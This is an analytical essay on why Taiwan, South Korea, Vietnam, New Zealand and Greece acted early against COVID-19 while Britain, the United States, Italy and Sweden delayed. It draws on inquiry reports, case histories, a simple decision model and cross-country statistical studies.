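An international alarm that reached every government on the same day can't by itself explain why one acted in January and another in March. Testing at home may explain part of the difference, but governments may also have given the same alarm different weight. The Independent Panel notes that some places began screening visitors almost as soon as news from Wuhan became public, weeks before the WHO declared an emergency. The WHO's advice could also have led governments to act differently, because those that followed it closely had less reason to restrict travel than those that made up their own minds. And a slow, non-binding alarm may help explain why so many countries were late, which comparing them with each other would not reveal.

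Testing mattered most where governments were waiting to see cases at home, because failing to find the virus could directly delay their response. Most countries began containment only after substantial domestic spread was evident, according to the article *How an outbreak became a pandemic*. Italy's government locked down the affected towns so soon after the first positive test that an earlier test would probably have led to an earlier local lockdown. However, the national lockdown came on 9 March, 18 days after that test. Infections that double every three days grow 64-fold in that time, so poor testing accounts for only part of Italy's delay. Britain's advisers also had case counts, but they misjudged the epidemic's speed from lagging data.

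Good testing was also partly a result of early concern, because a government that took the news from Wuhan seriously in January had more reason to order tests and approve them quickly. Testing explains even less about the handful of governments that, according to the Independent Panel, began a comprehensive response before confirming a case at home. They acted on much the same foreign reports that other governments had read.

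## What did the governments that acted early have in place?

Taiwan, South Korea and Vietnam had each fought an outbreak of a dangerous coronavirus in the previous 17 years. New Zealand and Greece had not, and they acted on later dates, but still before their hospitals came under strain. The table gives the dates of each government's first costly measure and a later one that affected daily life within the country, with the number of known domestic cases in brackets.

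| | First confirmed case | First costly measure | Later measure at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 January | 25 January: suspends tours to China (3) | 2 February: extends the school holiday (10) |
| South Korea | 20 January | 4 February: bars foreigners coming from Hubei (about 15) | 23 February: postpones the school year (about 600) |
| Vietnam | 23 January | 1 February: suspends flights to and from mainland China (6) | Early February: keeps schools shut after the New Year holiday (under 10) |
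| New Zealand | 28 February | 3 February: bars foreigners coming from China (0) | 25 March: national lockdown (about 200) |
| Greece | 26 February | 27 February: cancels carnival events (3) | 11 March: closes all schools (about 90) |

An early travel ban is not enough to make a government an early actor. Italy stopped flights from China at the end of January and the United States barred most foreign travellers from China on 2 February, but both then wasted most of February. The five governments in the table did more with the time, though South Korea used it for testing and New Zealand did little more until mid-March.

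### Taiwan

At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, somebody posted screenshots on the Taiwanese bulletin board PTT of messages in which the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang mentioned seven cases of SARS. An official at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control shared the post in a chat group. Philip Lo, the agency's deputy head, told the Taipei Times (2020) that he became alarmed when he saw the word "SARS". According to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019), the agency contacted its Chinese counterpart at 8 a.m. and also emailed the WHO. The same day, officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and pneumonia.

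These officials sounded relaxed in public. *CDC to check flights from Wuhan, plays down SARS rumors* reports that the agency's director-general called the inspections routine, and that Lo thought SARS was unlikely if Wuhan's information was accurate. Only 12 flights a week came from Wuhan, so the checks required very few resources.

*Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* puts Taiwan's first border closure one day after China's first reported case, compared with an average of about 50 days in 49 other countries and territories. It also puts that closure 21 days before Taiwan's own first case, which means 31 December. Taiwan didn't close its border that day, so the "closure" must be the flight checks.

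The expensive steps came more than three weeks later, though still very early. Taiwan activated its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January and announced its first case the next day, a woman who had flown home from Wuhan. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Taiwan timely identifies first imported case of 2019 novel coronavirus infection* (2020) credits the onboard checks with finding her. Taiwan barred residents of Wuhan on 23 January, but China locked down the city that day, so few could have come anyway. Taiwan then banned mask exports on 24 January, suspended tours to China on 25 January, Lunar New Year's Day, and barred all Chinese nationals on 6 February. These measures were a sacrifice for an island that had received 2.71 million visitors from the mainland in 2019.

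Taiwan built most of its system for responding to epidemics after SARS, which killed 73 people there in 2003. During that outbreak, central and local officials disagreed about who was in charge, and no body could coordinate the ministries. The legislature then amended the Communicable Disease Control Act. The health ministry alone now decides whether an outbreak is an emergency (Lin, Wu and Wu, *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, 2020). With the cabinet's approval, it can also set up a command centre, whose commander directs private organisations and government agencies at every level (Taiwan Ministry of Health and Welfare, *SARS experience*, 2020). Health staff have held regular drills since SARS.

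*Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) reports that on 20 January the government also had 44 million surgical masks and 1,100 isolation rooms built to keep contaminated air in under its control. A week later, officials linked health insurance records to immigration records in one day, so that doctors could see whether a patient had been in an affected area. The paper lists at least 124 separate actions in the command centre's first five weeks. But the system still missed some risks. On 31 January, while officials were focused on air travel, Taiwan let passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess go ashore near Taipei, and the ship was later found to have many infected people on board.

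Taiwan had other reasons to move early besides its institutions. Lin and his co-authors stress that China's opposition had kept Taiwan out of the WHO, so its governments had learned to rely on themselves, and that the governing party distrusted Chinese statements. A cabinet with those doubts would not wait for Beijing to confirm that a disease was spreading. The command centre probably enabled Taiwan to take so many steps so quickly, but distrust of Beijing may be an equally good explanation of why it wanted to act early.

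### South Korea

South Korea's formative experience was a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. One traveller brought it into the country, it spread through hospitals, and 38 of the 186 people infected died. Testing was a bottleneck. No test had regulatory approval, so private laboratories had to rely on products sold only for research. They joined the testing effort in early June, around the time new infections began to fall, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025).

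Parliament then revised the infectious disease law to give the disease control agency more power over regional governments and private firms. The budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and about half of it went to research and development (Lee, 2020, *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*). The government also created an emergency route for approving tests without an ordinary licence.

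The agency first used this route in 2016 for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to get approved tests into private laboratories. In 2020 the same steps took 10 days. Park and colleagues, who work for the agency, attribute much of the speedup to the earlier experience, since the COVID-19 test used the same basic technique and officials could reuse the procedures. They add that the process would have taken far longer if South Korea had needed to import its tests.

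On 17 December 2019, the agency's experts also rehearsed their response to an imaginary outbreak in which a South Korean family returns from China with an unexplained pneumonia. According to Kim, Kang and colleagues in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, the experts learned from the exercise that they needed a test for coronaviruses in general, including ones from animals. They had one ready in early January, before anybody had published a test for the new virus. On 19 January, a woman from Wuhan arrived at Incheon airport with a fever. Her sample tested negative for eight common respiratory viruses and positive on the general coronavirus test, and its genetic sequence matched the genome from China. South Korea confirmed its first case the next day.

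Lee Sang-won, who led the exercise, called its resemblance to real events "blind luck" (Reuters report published by RNZ, *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response*, 2020). The timing was lucky, but the choice of a coronavirus was less so because the planners had MERS in mind.

On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies away from their Lunar New Year holiday to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. As The Japan Times (2020) reports, they asked for tests immediately and promised quick approval. The officials' agency published its own testing method two days later, and regulators approved the first product on 4 February. Private hospitals and laboratories began testing on 7 February, which raised national capacity from about 2,000 tests a day towards 20,000. A large outbreak at a church in Daegu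 came to light on 18 February. If officials had waited for that outbreak and then taken as long as they did with Zika, private laboratories would have started testing in mid-April.

The January meeting took place because officials judged that a respiratory virus with four known cases could spread widely, not because cases had reached a preset number. Park and colleagues doubt that any fixed count could replace such a judgement. The agency later decided against a similar expansion for mpox, which spread mainly through close physical contact and was less deadly.

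South Korea began testing quickly but was much slower to close anything. It postponed the school year only when it raised its national alert to the highest level, with about 600 known cases, and it never banned entry from the whole of China, though some Korean experts wanted it to. Its preparations were also incomplete, as it had not built the specialised infectious disease hospitals it planned after MERS, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*. South Korea is a borderline case under a strict definition of early action, because approving tests in a week risked unreliable results but disrupted few lives. The tests also helped it keep more of the country open.

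### Vietnam

Vietnam had 63 SARS cases in 2003 and contained the outbreak within about two months. In 2019 it was still much poorer than the other four countries, with a national income per person about a fifth of South Korea's. It reported its first two COVID-19 cases, a man from Wuhan and his son, on 23 January 2020. The next day it cancelled flights to Wuhan, which caused little extra disruption because China had already closed the city's airport. On 1 February, with six known cases, the prime minister declared an epidemic and the country suspended flights to and from all of mainland China, its largest trading partner. Provinces kept schools shut after the New Year holiday. On 13 February, when the whole country had 16 known cases, the authorities sealed off Son Loi, a rural commune of about 10,000 people north of Hanoi, for 20 days.

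Vietnamese officials said openly that their hospitals were weak. The head of Ho Chi Minh City's government warned that the city, with over eight million people, had only 900 intensive care beds. Vietnam lacked the money to manage a large outbreak and at first could not test on South Korea's scale, so it traced contacts and quarantined people in large numbers.

Vietnam had practised for a similar outbreak. In August 2018, its health ministry staged a three-day exercise in Quang Ninh, a province on the Chinese border. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* describes how actors played patients with severe pneumonia and gave hints such as recent travel to the Middle East. Local staff did not know the cause and had to work out that it was MERS. This kind of practice is relevant to the contact tracing Vietnam relied on in 2020, though nobody can say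 how much difference one exercise in one province made.

One-party rule does not seem to be the main reason for Vietnam's speed, though it does let a government seal off a village without facing an opposition in parliament. *Who's First Wins?* (Gaub and Boswinkel, 2020) compared 12 other countries and found no consistent link between political system and speed. China, also a one-party state, let millions of people leave Wuhan before the lockdown.

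### New Zealand and Greece

New Zealand barred foreign travellers from China on 3 February but did relatively little else until the middle of March. On 14 March, with six known cases, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that almost everybody entering the country would have to isolate for 14 days. Five days later the government closed the border to most foreigners, and on 25 March it began a national lockdown. New Zealand had no deaths at that point, whereas Britain had more than 300 when it locked down two days earlier.

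According to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* (Tang, Caniza and colleagues, 2022), New Zealand was the first country to test its pandemic plan in a national exercise, in 2001, and it began a new round of planning and exercises across government in 2017. But the planners had influenza in mind. They wanted to keep a virus out and stamp out the first clusters, but assumed that it would eventually spread anyway, and they did not envisage ordering the whole country to stay at home.

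Italy's outbreak seems to have changed the New Zealand government's mind. When Ardern announced the lockdown on 23 March, she pointed out that New Zealand had 102 cases and that Italy had once had the same number. New Zealand had fewer than five intensive care beds per 100,000 people, which is low for a rich country, and its contact tracers were already struggling with fewer than 100 new cases a day. Scientists also offered an alternative to the influenza plan. Michael Baker, an epidemiologist who advised the health ministry, argued that China had shown the virus could be eliminated, and that a short, strict lockdown would work best before the virus had spread widely.

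Greece had less in place. It had recorded no SARS cases in 2003, and a decade of austerity had cut its health budget. It had fewer than 600 intensive care beds for nearly 11 million people, more than a fifth of them over 65. It found its first case on 26 February, in a woman who had been to Milan. The next day the government cancelled carnival events nationwide, including those in Patras, one of Europe's largest carnivals. It closed schools on 11 March, the day before the country's first death, and ordered people to stay at home from 23 March, after 15 deaths.

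Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis relied on a committee of scientists led by Sotiris Tsiodras, a professor of infectious diseases who briefed the public on television every evening. Both men could see hospitals overflowing in northern Italy, which had far more intensive care beds than Greece. Greece was more exposed than New Zealand because it had land borders and regular flights from Milan, and it had less time to watch the outbreak abroad.

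### Which causes hold up?

Taiwan is the strongest evidence that standing authority helped, because one body could give orders to every ministry from 20 January. South Korea's agency also used powers it had lacked in 2015. But Greece's cabinet gave itself broad emergency powers by decree on 25 February, one day before the country's first case. New Zealand's High Court later ruled that the stay-at-home order was justified but had been unlawful for its first nine days. A government determined to act could evidently create the authority it needed, or act without it. Emergency powers also do not guarantee speed. In the United States, the emergency declaration of 31 January subjected tests developed by hospitals and universities to more scrutiny than usual, according to The Japan Times.

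South Korea provides the clearest evidence that rehearsal helped, because its exercise led to a general coronavirus test that detected the country's first case. Vietnam and Taiwan also held drills, but the evidence there is weaker because no similar record links a drill to a decision. New Zealand had to go beyond the plan it had practised. Exercises probably help more with technical work, such as preparing a test or tracing contacts, than with political decisions, such as closing a border or a school.

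Contracts and stocks seem to have affected what governments did more than when they did it. Taiwan had masks and South Korea had test makers, and both avoided a national lockdown that spring. New Zealand and Greece had little of either and relied on closures. Supplies can also lead governments to act sooner, because a minister with only expensive options has more reason to wait, but New Zealand and Greece still imposed their closures early.

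Scientists had unusually direct access to leaders in Taiwan and Greece, and Taiwan's vice president was an epidemiologist. In South Korea, access to the president mattered less because the disease control agency could call in the test makers on its own initiative. Access helps only if scientists advise leaders to act. Britain's prime minister also had direct access to scientists, but they underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing.

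Public memory of an earlier epidemic is the most intuitive explanation, but it fits only some of the cases. A single word alarmed Lo, and Lee Sang-won told Reuters that his team's motto after MERS was "never again". A poll cited in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* found that South Koreans followed health advice more closely in 2020 than in 2015. But New Zealand and Greece acted early without such memories. Canada lost 44 people to SARS, yet Gaub and Boswinkel date its first large-scale measures to 13 March, about seven weeks after its first case. China, where SARS began, was slow too. In the Asian cases, memory also led to the laws, drills and stockpiles, so we can't tell from those cases whether memory or the institutions mattered more.

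Vietnam, New Zealand and Greece fit the explanation that governments acted early because they knew their health systems were weak. Tang and colleagues suggest that fragile health systems also explain why some governments in other regions imposed restrictions promptly, while rich Western countries with well-resourced hospitals waited. The explanation does not fit South Korea, which had more hospital beds per person than almost any other rich country. Some governments with weak hospitals also did not act early. Tang and colleagues note that Mexico's leaders played down the danger.

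In all five countries, the people in charge seem to have believed that an uncontrolled outbreak would be a disaster for their own country in particular. Some had learned this from SARS or MERS, and others by comparing Italy's hospitals with their own. The weakness of this explanation is that the belief is easy to infer from the action. Lo and Lee described their alarm only in March and April 2020, when it already looked wise. Ardern's comparison with Italy is better evidence because she made it on the day she announced the lockdown.

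### Were these cases picked because they succeeded?

The five governments that acted early can help rule out what was necessary, but they can't establish what was enough, because a government that waited may have had the same laws, drills and advisers. New Zealand and Greece acted early without experience of SARS, so that experience was not necessary. Greece's case suggests that a well-funded health system probably wasn't either. Canada and China had experience of SARS but did not act early, so that experience was not enough.

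Choosing countries for their low death tolls would leave out governments that acted early and still did badly. Peru declared a national lockdown on 15 March with 71 known cases. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* (Baum, Musolino and colleagues, 2024) gives Peru 398 excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 2020, the highest rate among the 16 countries studied. Greece is a partial example. It had recorded fewer than 700 COVID-19 deaths by the end of October 2020, but nearly 5,000 by the end of the year.

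Baum and colleagues chose countries that had performed well and countries that had performed badly. They concluded that effective responses had the head of government in charge, with technical support from health agencies, and that leaders' willingness to accept scientific advice was vital. This supports the view that access to experts is important. However, they were explaining deaths rather than how quickly governments acted, and the country experts gave their accounts between July 2021 and March 2023, when they already knew which countries had done well.

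Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these problems. South Korea had no emergency route for approving tests when it faced a new coronavirus in 2015, and private laboratories began testing only around the peak of the outbreak. The route was in place by the time another new coronavirus arrived in 2020, and private laboratories were testing before the Daegu outbreak came to light. The country's biotech industry had also grown by then, partly with public money, and the later virus spread more easily outside hospitals. Even so, the change in procedure is a more likely cause of the faster testing than any lasting feature of the country, such as its culture or geography, because those were much the same in 2015.

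## Why did governments with plans and experts wait?

Britain, the United States, Italy and Sweden all had pandemic plans and respected epidemiologists, but none of them imposed strict measures nationwide before March 2020. Official inquiries provide the best evidence of why, because they can obtain internal documents that show what leaders knew at the time. The most thorough is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, has reported separately on the country's preparations and on its leaders' decisions. Sweden's government-appointed Corona Commission published its final report in February 2022. Italy's delay led to a criminal investigation. The United States never set up an independent national commission, so much of the American evidence comes from leaked documents and journalism.

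### A plan for influenza

Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners focused mainly on coping with a virus that would spread whatever they did, so they gave little attention to preventing infections and never built a testing and tracing system that could expand quickly. The government virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived, but kept its central assumption. In its action plan of 3 March 2020, the government still assumed it could slow the spread but not stop it, according to the executive summary of Hallett's second report, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

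The British government reasonably worried about influenza, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could pass on. Isolating the sick does much less to stop such a virus, and counting the sick gives a misleading picture of how far it has spread.

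The planners had a chance to notice the gap in 2016, when English health officials held Exercise Alice, about an imported outbreak of MERS, the disease that had struck South Korea the year before. One action point was to compare quarantining exposed people with letting them monitor themselves. South Korea rebuilt its testing system after MERS, but Hallett found that Britain learned too little from its exercises.

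Britain's reputation for preparedness made the problem worse, because leaders who believe they have a good plan have less reason to ask what it contains. Jenny Harries, then England's deputy chief medical officer, called the country an "international exemplar" of preparedness at an early press conference, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Officials gave Prime Minister Boris Johnson similar assurances in private.

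Having the wrong plan can't explain the whole delay, because New Zealand also had an influenza plan and dropped it in time. Mengesha and colleagues, writing about AI, suggest that governments should develop abilities useful in many crises instead of preparing only for the most likely one. South Korea's general coronavirus test is a good example.

### The American playbook and Crimson Contagion

The United States had a plan that did mention new coronaviruses. Staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote the 69-page outbreak playbook in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It had four colour-coded levels: green for normal operations, yellow for an elevated threat, orange for a credible threat, and red for a declared public health emergency. At each level, officials were supposed to work through a list of questions, such as whether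 health workers had enough protective equipment. If they did, officials should ask what would signal that supplies were running out, and if not, whether to release equipment from the national stockpile.

Politico, which revealed the playbook in March 2020, reported that officials had briefed the Trump administration on it in 2017 but that the administration never formally adopted it. A spokesperson said that later plans had replaced it. The playbook might not have made much difference, because its questions left most decisions open. When the health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, which corresponded to the playbook's red level, officials could have gone through every question that day and still decided to wait.

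The government had also rehearsed for a pandemic in Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that the health department ran from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, and the forecast was 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths. A draft report from that October, obtained by The New York Times, described a lack of money, too little domestic production of protective equipment, and confusion over which federal agency was in charge. During the exercises, states and cities had also made conflicting decisions about closing schools.

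Fixing these problems would have required money and new laws, and the real virus appeared within three months. The main exercise also began with the virus already spreading in the United States, so participants practised managing an epidemic but not deciding whether to act before one. Some did apply what they had learned. Robert Kadlec, the health official whose office ran the exercise, was among those who concluded in late February 2020 that the country would need distancing measures. The White House recommended them nationwide about three weeks later. The exercise seems to have prepared the advisers better than the leaders they advised.

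### Waiting for better evidence

British ministers knew early on how bad the epidemic could become, because their advisers had told them that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. They did not appreciate how likely that outcome was becoming. Johnson did not chair COBR, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday. Hallett attributes Johnson's lack of urgency partly to optimism and partly to earlier disease scares that had little effect in Britain.

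The main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on 22 January. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) explains that SAGE gives ministers a single consensus view. This is easier to use than a dozen opinions, but it can hide how worried some scientists are. The even split in the WHO's emergency committee that same week had a similar effect.

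In early March, SAGE advised the government to delay restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. It believed that most people would eventually catch the virus, so restrictions could only flatten the peak, and that people would obey them for only a few weeks, so the government should save those weeks for when hospitals were busiest. But the government also had to know when the peak would come. On 2 March officials thought it was about eight weeks away. That is about ten doublings at the five to six days SAGE assumed for each, but at the true pace ten doublings take only a month.

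Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, both raised the concern that people would tire of restrictions, which became known as "behavioural fatigue". Hallett found that the idea had no basis in behavioural science. Robert West, who sat on SAGE's behavioural science group, said much the same in July 2020, according to *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* (Wood, 2020). Hallett also found that nobody was clearly accountable for the idea, because several teams in Whitehall gave advice on behaviour. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a witness said the idea came from a broader view in government that the public reasons badly and becomes part of the problem in a crisis.

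The fear had some basis. In 2021, Anna Petherick and colleagues analysed surveys from 14 countries and found that people kept their distance somewhat less as 2020 went on. But the decline was gradual, so it was a poor reason to delay the first restrictions by even a week.

According to the BBC, Hallett found that Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment, and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. She called this the wrong approach, because the virus was already widespread in Britain. The WHO was itself waiting for evidence from its member states. If each country waits for the others, they will agree only after the virus has spread in many of them.

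Meanwhile, the government did not know how many people were infected. Whitty told the Inquiry that working without fast, reliable data was like "driving in the dark", according to the BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*. Britain had 39 official cases on 3 March. By 13 March, SAGE had concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, perhaps thousands of new ones a day. It also concluded that they would overwhelm hospitals even with isolation and distancing. Over the next few days, the government abandoned its plan to wait for the peak.

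Sweden's Corona Commission found a similar reluctance to act on incomplete evidence. The Public Health Agency dominated the response, and the government relied too heavily on the agency's judgement. The Commission saw uncertainty as a reason for precaution. In late February many Swedes came back from skiing holidays in the Alps, and the Commission thought the authorities should have urged people returning from high-risk areas to stay at home for at least a week, even if they felt well. It also thought Sweden should have introduced stricter limits on gatherings and temporarily closed some indoor venues in March.

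The Commission nevertheless endorsed Sweden's general reliance on advice and its decision to keep primary schools open. It criticised the government mainly for being slow, so its findings don't imply that Sweden should have locked down. They suggest that even relatively mild measures can come too late.

### Few steps between advice and lockdown

The UK government's retrospective technical report, *chapter 8 non pharmaceutical interventions*, describes lockdown as the extreme end of a spectrum that includes restrictions on hospitality, schools and public transport. In early 2020 British ministers had no worked-out plan for moving along that spectrum. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, called it remarkable that none of the country's four governments had planned for a possible lockdown. They had not planned how to end one either.

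Britain then introduced its measures in quick succession. On 13 March the government told people with symptoms to isolate for a week, and on 16 March it advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. It closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March and announced the lockdown on 23 March. Because of the nine-day lag in case counts, ministers ordered the lockdown before they could tell whether their advice of the previous week had worked. They could not safely wait to find out, because London's intensive care units were on course to fill up within ten days. Hallett concluded that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, there would at least have been time to see their effect.

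Britain did have the legal power to act. On 2 March, COBR considered the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations immediately but requires Parliament to approve them within seven days. Officials advised against using it, partly because the Act is for urgent events and they thought they had eight weeks to pass an ordinary law. They also worried about how it would look. One note warned that the first ever use of the Act "might be seen as an overreaction or failure to prepare". A briefing for Johnson said it would signal a "lack of grip".

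Ministers chose to pass a new law, which took effect on 25 March, two days after Johnson announced the lockdown. The new law did not contain a specific lockdown power, and ministers used a public health act from 1984 instead. They could have used that act weeks earlier, so the legal debate probably did little to delay the lockdown. The debate is better evidence of how much time officials thought they had and how they expected early action to look.

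### Who was supposed to decide?

Italy's regions run their own health services, and the neighbouring regions of Lombardy and Veneto responded differently to outbreaks detected within a day of each other. Italy's first known COVID-19 victim had lived in Vo', a town of about 3,000 people in Veneto. In late February, while the town was under lockdown, the regional authorities tested most of its population. Enrico Lavezzo and colleagues (2020) reported that 2.6% of those tested were infected, and that over 40% of the infections they found caused no symptoms. Veneto went on to test widely, including contacts who felt well, and treated many patients at home. Lombardy mostly tested people with symptoms and relied more on its hospitals, where the virus spread among patients and staff.

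By the end of May, Lombardy had recorded about 16,000 deaths among 10 million people, and Veneto about 1,900 among 5 million. Lombardy's death rate was about four times Veneto's, but testing policy explains only part of the difference. Lombardy's outbreak was already much larger when doctors discovered it, so testing everyone around each case would have been far harder. Veneto also did badly in the second wave that autumn.

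Lombardy is the clearest example of delay where two authorities shared the power to act. The towns of Nembro and Alzano Lombardo, near Bergamo, had a fast-growing outbreak by the end of February. On 3 March the national government's scientific committee recommended sealing them off, as the government had done with eleven other towns. Both the national government and the region could have given the order, but neither did, and each later said that it was the other's responsibility. On 8 March the government restricted movement across the whole of Lombardy. Deaths from all causes in Bergamo province that month were more than six times the usual number.

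Prosecutors in Bergamo investigated the delay. Their expert, the microbiologist Andrea Crisanti, who had worked on the Vo' study, estimated that closing the two towns on 27 February would have prevented more than 4,000 deaths. In June 2023 a court in Brescia dismissed the accusations against the former prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, and his health minister. Among other things, it found no proof that an earlier closure would have saved the victims named in the case. The ruling was about criminal guilt, so it does not settle whether the delay was a mistake.

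Divided authority does not always slow governments down. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* (Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font, 2021) compared how many known cases per million people OECD countries had when they first imposed hard measures, such as closing schools or borders. Federal countries acted at lower case levels than unitary ones. This is weak evidence, since the OECD has only about eight federal countries. A plausible reason for the difference is that when several authorities can act independently, the most worried one can go first. For instance, six counties around San Francisco Bay ordered residents to stay at home on 16 March, before any American state did.

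The arrangement fails when each authority can leave the decision to another, as in Nembro and Alzano. Britain had a milder form of this problem. The Welsh Cabinet did not discuss COVID-19 until 25 February, and Hallett found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on the UK government to lead. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, asked to attend COBR but was refused until 16 March, because officials thought it inappropriate to invite one mayor without the others.

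### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

Even a warning could have immediate economic and political consequences. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned Americans that the virus would probably spread in the country and might severely disrupt daily life. Stock markets fell, and according to The New York Times, President Trump was furious. The White House did not issue national distancing guidelines until 16 March, almost three weeks later.

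Bel and colleagues use a simple model to show why waiting is usually a mistake for a government that expects its hospitals to be overwhelmed. The model covers a few periods, and hard measures reduce output by the same amount in whichever period the government uses them. Using them early means fewer people are infected in every later period, which saves lives without losing more output. A rational government that cares about welfare would therefore delay only if it underestimated the risk or overestimated its hospitals' capacity.

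The model leaves out the best argument for waiting, which is that the threat may turn out to be smaller than feared. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that it is real, and that a week's wait would settle the question. Strict measures cost $C$, the epidemic does harm $H$ if the government acts now, and a week's delay multiplies that harm by $g$. Acting now has an expected cost of $C + pH$. Waiting has an expected cost of $pC + pgH$, because the government pays for the measures only if it needs them. Acting now is better when

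$$pH(g-1) > (1-p)C.$$

If the measures and the threat would do equal damage, so that $C = H$, this simplifies to $p > 1/g$. When cases double every three days, $g$ is about five, and the government should act if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threat is real. With the slower doubling that SAGE assumed, the threshold rises to about 40%. Underestimating the speed of an epidemic therefore makes it seem reasonable to wait for stronger evidence.

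Bel and colleagues' data fit the idea that expected costs and confidence in hospitals held governments back. Countries that depended more on trade and tourism, or spent more on health care, had more known cases when they acted. Trade and tourism together accounted for 37% of the model's explanatory power, and health spending for about 27%. However, rich countries could test more people, which would raise their known cases and make them look slower than they were. Countries whose first case came after others had imposed hard measures acted at a lower level of cases. The paper found no consistent effect of ideology or of leaders' need to stay in office, though Messonnier's experience suggests that politics mattered in at least one country.

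### How much of this is hindsight?

Ministers had a real defence. Before March, only China had used lockdowns on this scale against the new virus, and nobody knew whether a democracy could enforce one. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College later told The Times that British scientists had thought Europe could not do what China had done, until Italy did it. The correct warnings are also easier to pick out in hindsight than they were for ministers who were hearing many others. Hallett accepts that leaders faced "unenviable choices" under extreme pressure and at first without good data. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, has nevertheless accused her inquiry of rewriting history.

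Hindsight does weaken her finding that the lockdown should have begun exactly a week earlier, because that finding depends partly on modelling done afterwards. It is a much weaker defence of the governments' inaction in February. She argues only that Britain's governments should have been planning urgently that month for what might come, not that they should have locked down. They knew about the worst case and knew that their testing was too limited for a low case count to be reassuring. Planning would have done little harm even if the virus had faded away.

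Some people also objected at the time. On 14 March four county councillors in Devon publicly urged the government to bring distancing forward, and within days more than 600 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter questioning behavioural fatigue. These objections show that people could conclude that waiting was a mistake without knowing the outcome, but they do not prove that ministers should have known better, because almost any decision has some critics who turn out to be right.

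The second wave is a better test of the defence, because by autumn 2020 Britain had far more testing and had already been through a lockdown. Its governments were mostly late again. In September SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but England did not lock down until 5 November. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week lockdown on 23 October. Scotland imposed strict local measures quickly, and its cases rose more slowly.

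Thin evidence can't be the main reason for the autumn delays, so it may not have been the main reason in March either. The two decisions did differ, since by autumn ministers had seen what a lockdown did to schools and businesses and were more reluctant to order another. But better data on the virus could not remove that reluctance.

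## What do comparisons across many countries show?

Statistical comparisons can test whether explanations that seem to fit Taiwan or Britain also hold across a hundred or more countries. In most of them, researchers score each country on how quickly its government acted, then look for characteristics that went with quick action, holding factors such as income and region constant.

The results conflict more than the case histories suggest. Studies disagree about whether past epidemics, effective bureaucracies and democracy led governments to act sooner or later. They agree much more that governments tended to act when other governments did. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between groups of countries, but much of it arises because researchers started counting from different dates.

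### Past epidemics

In 2003, SARS killed people in mainland China and ten other countries and territories. Ru, Yang and Zou (2021) report in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* that governments with SARS experience imposed distancing measures faster in 2020, and that people in those countries paid attention to COVID-19 sooner.

The evidence on public attention is fairly good. In a 2020 working paper, Ru, Yang and Zou compared Google searches for "coronavirus" in 178 countries and territories between 20 and 31 January, when only 25 of them had a confirmed case. Google scores search interest from 0 to 100, and the average was 9. In places where people had died of SARS, the score was about 19 points higher, after controlling for wealth, population, continent, trade with China and known COVID-19 cases.

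The evidence on governments is harder to interpret. The working paper followed 142 countries from the day of each one's first confirmed case until it imposed the strictest version of a measure, such as closing every school. It used a Cox model, which estimates the daily chance that a government that hasn't yet acted will do so. Leaving out the control variables, that chance is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta_1 \ln(1+c) + \beta_2 S \ln(1+c) + \beta_3 S\big),$$

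where $c$ is the number of known cases and $S$ is 1 if SARS killed anyone in the country and 0 if it did not. For school closures, $\beta_1$ is 0.602 and $\beta_2$ is 0.738. A tenfold rise in known cases therefore multiplied the daily chance of closing schools by about 4 in countries without SARS deaths, and by about 22 in countries with them. The other five measures showed the same pattern, though it was much weaker for bans on public events and gatherings.

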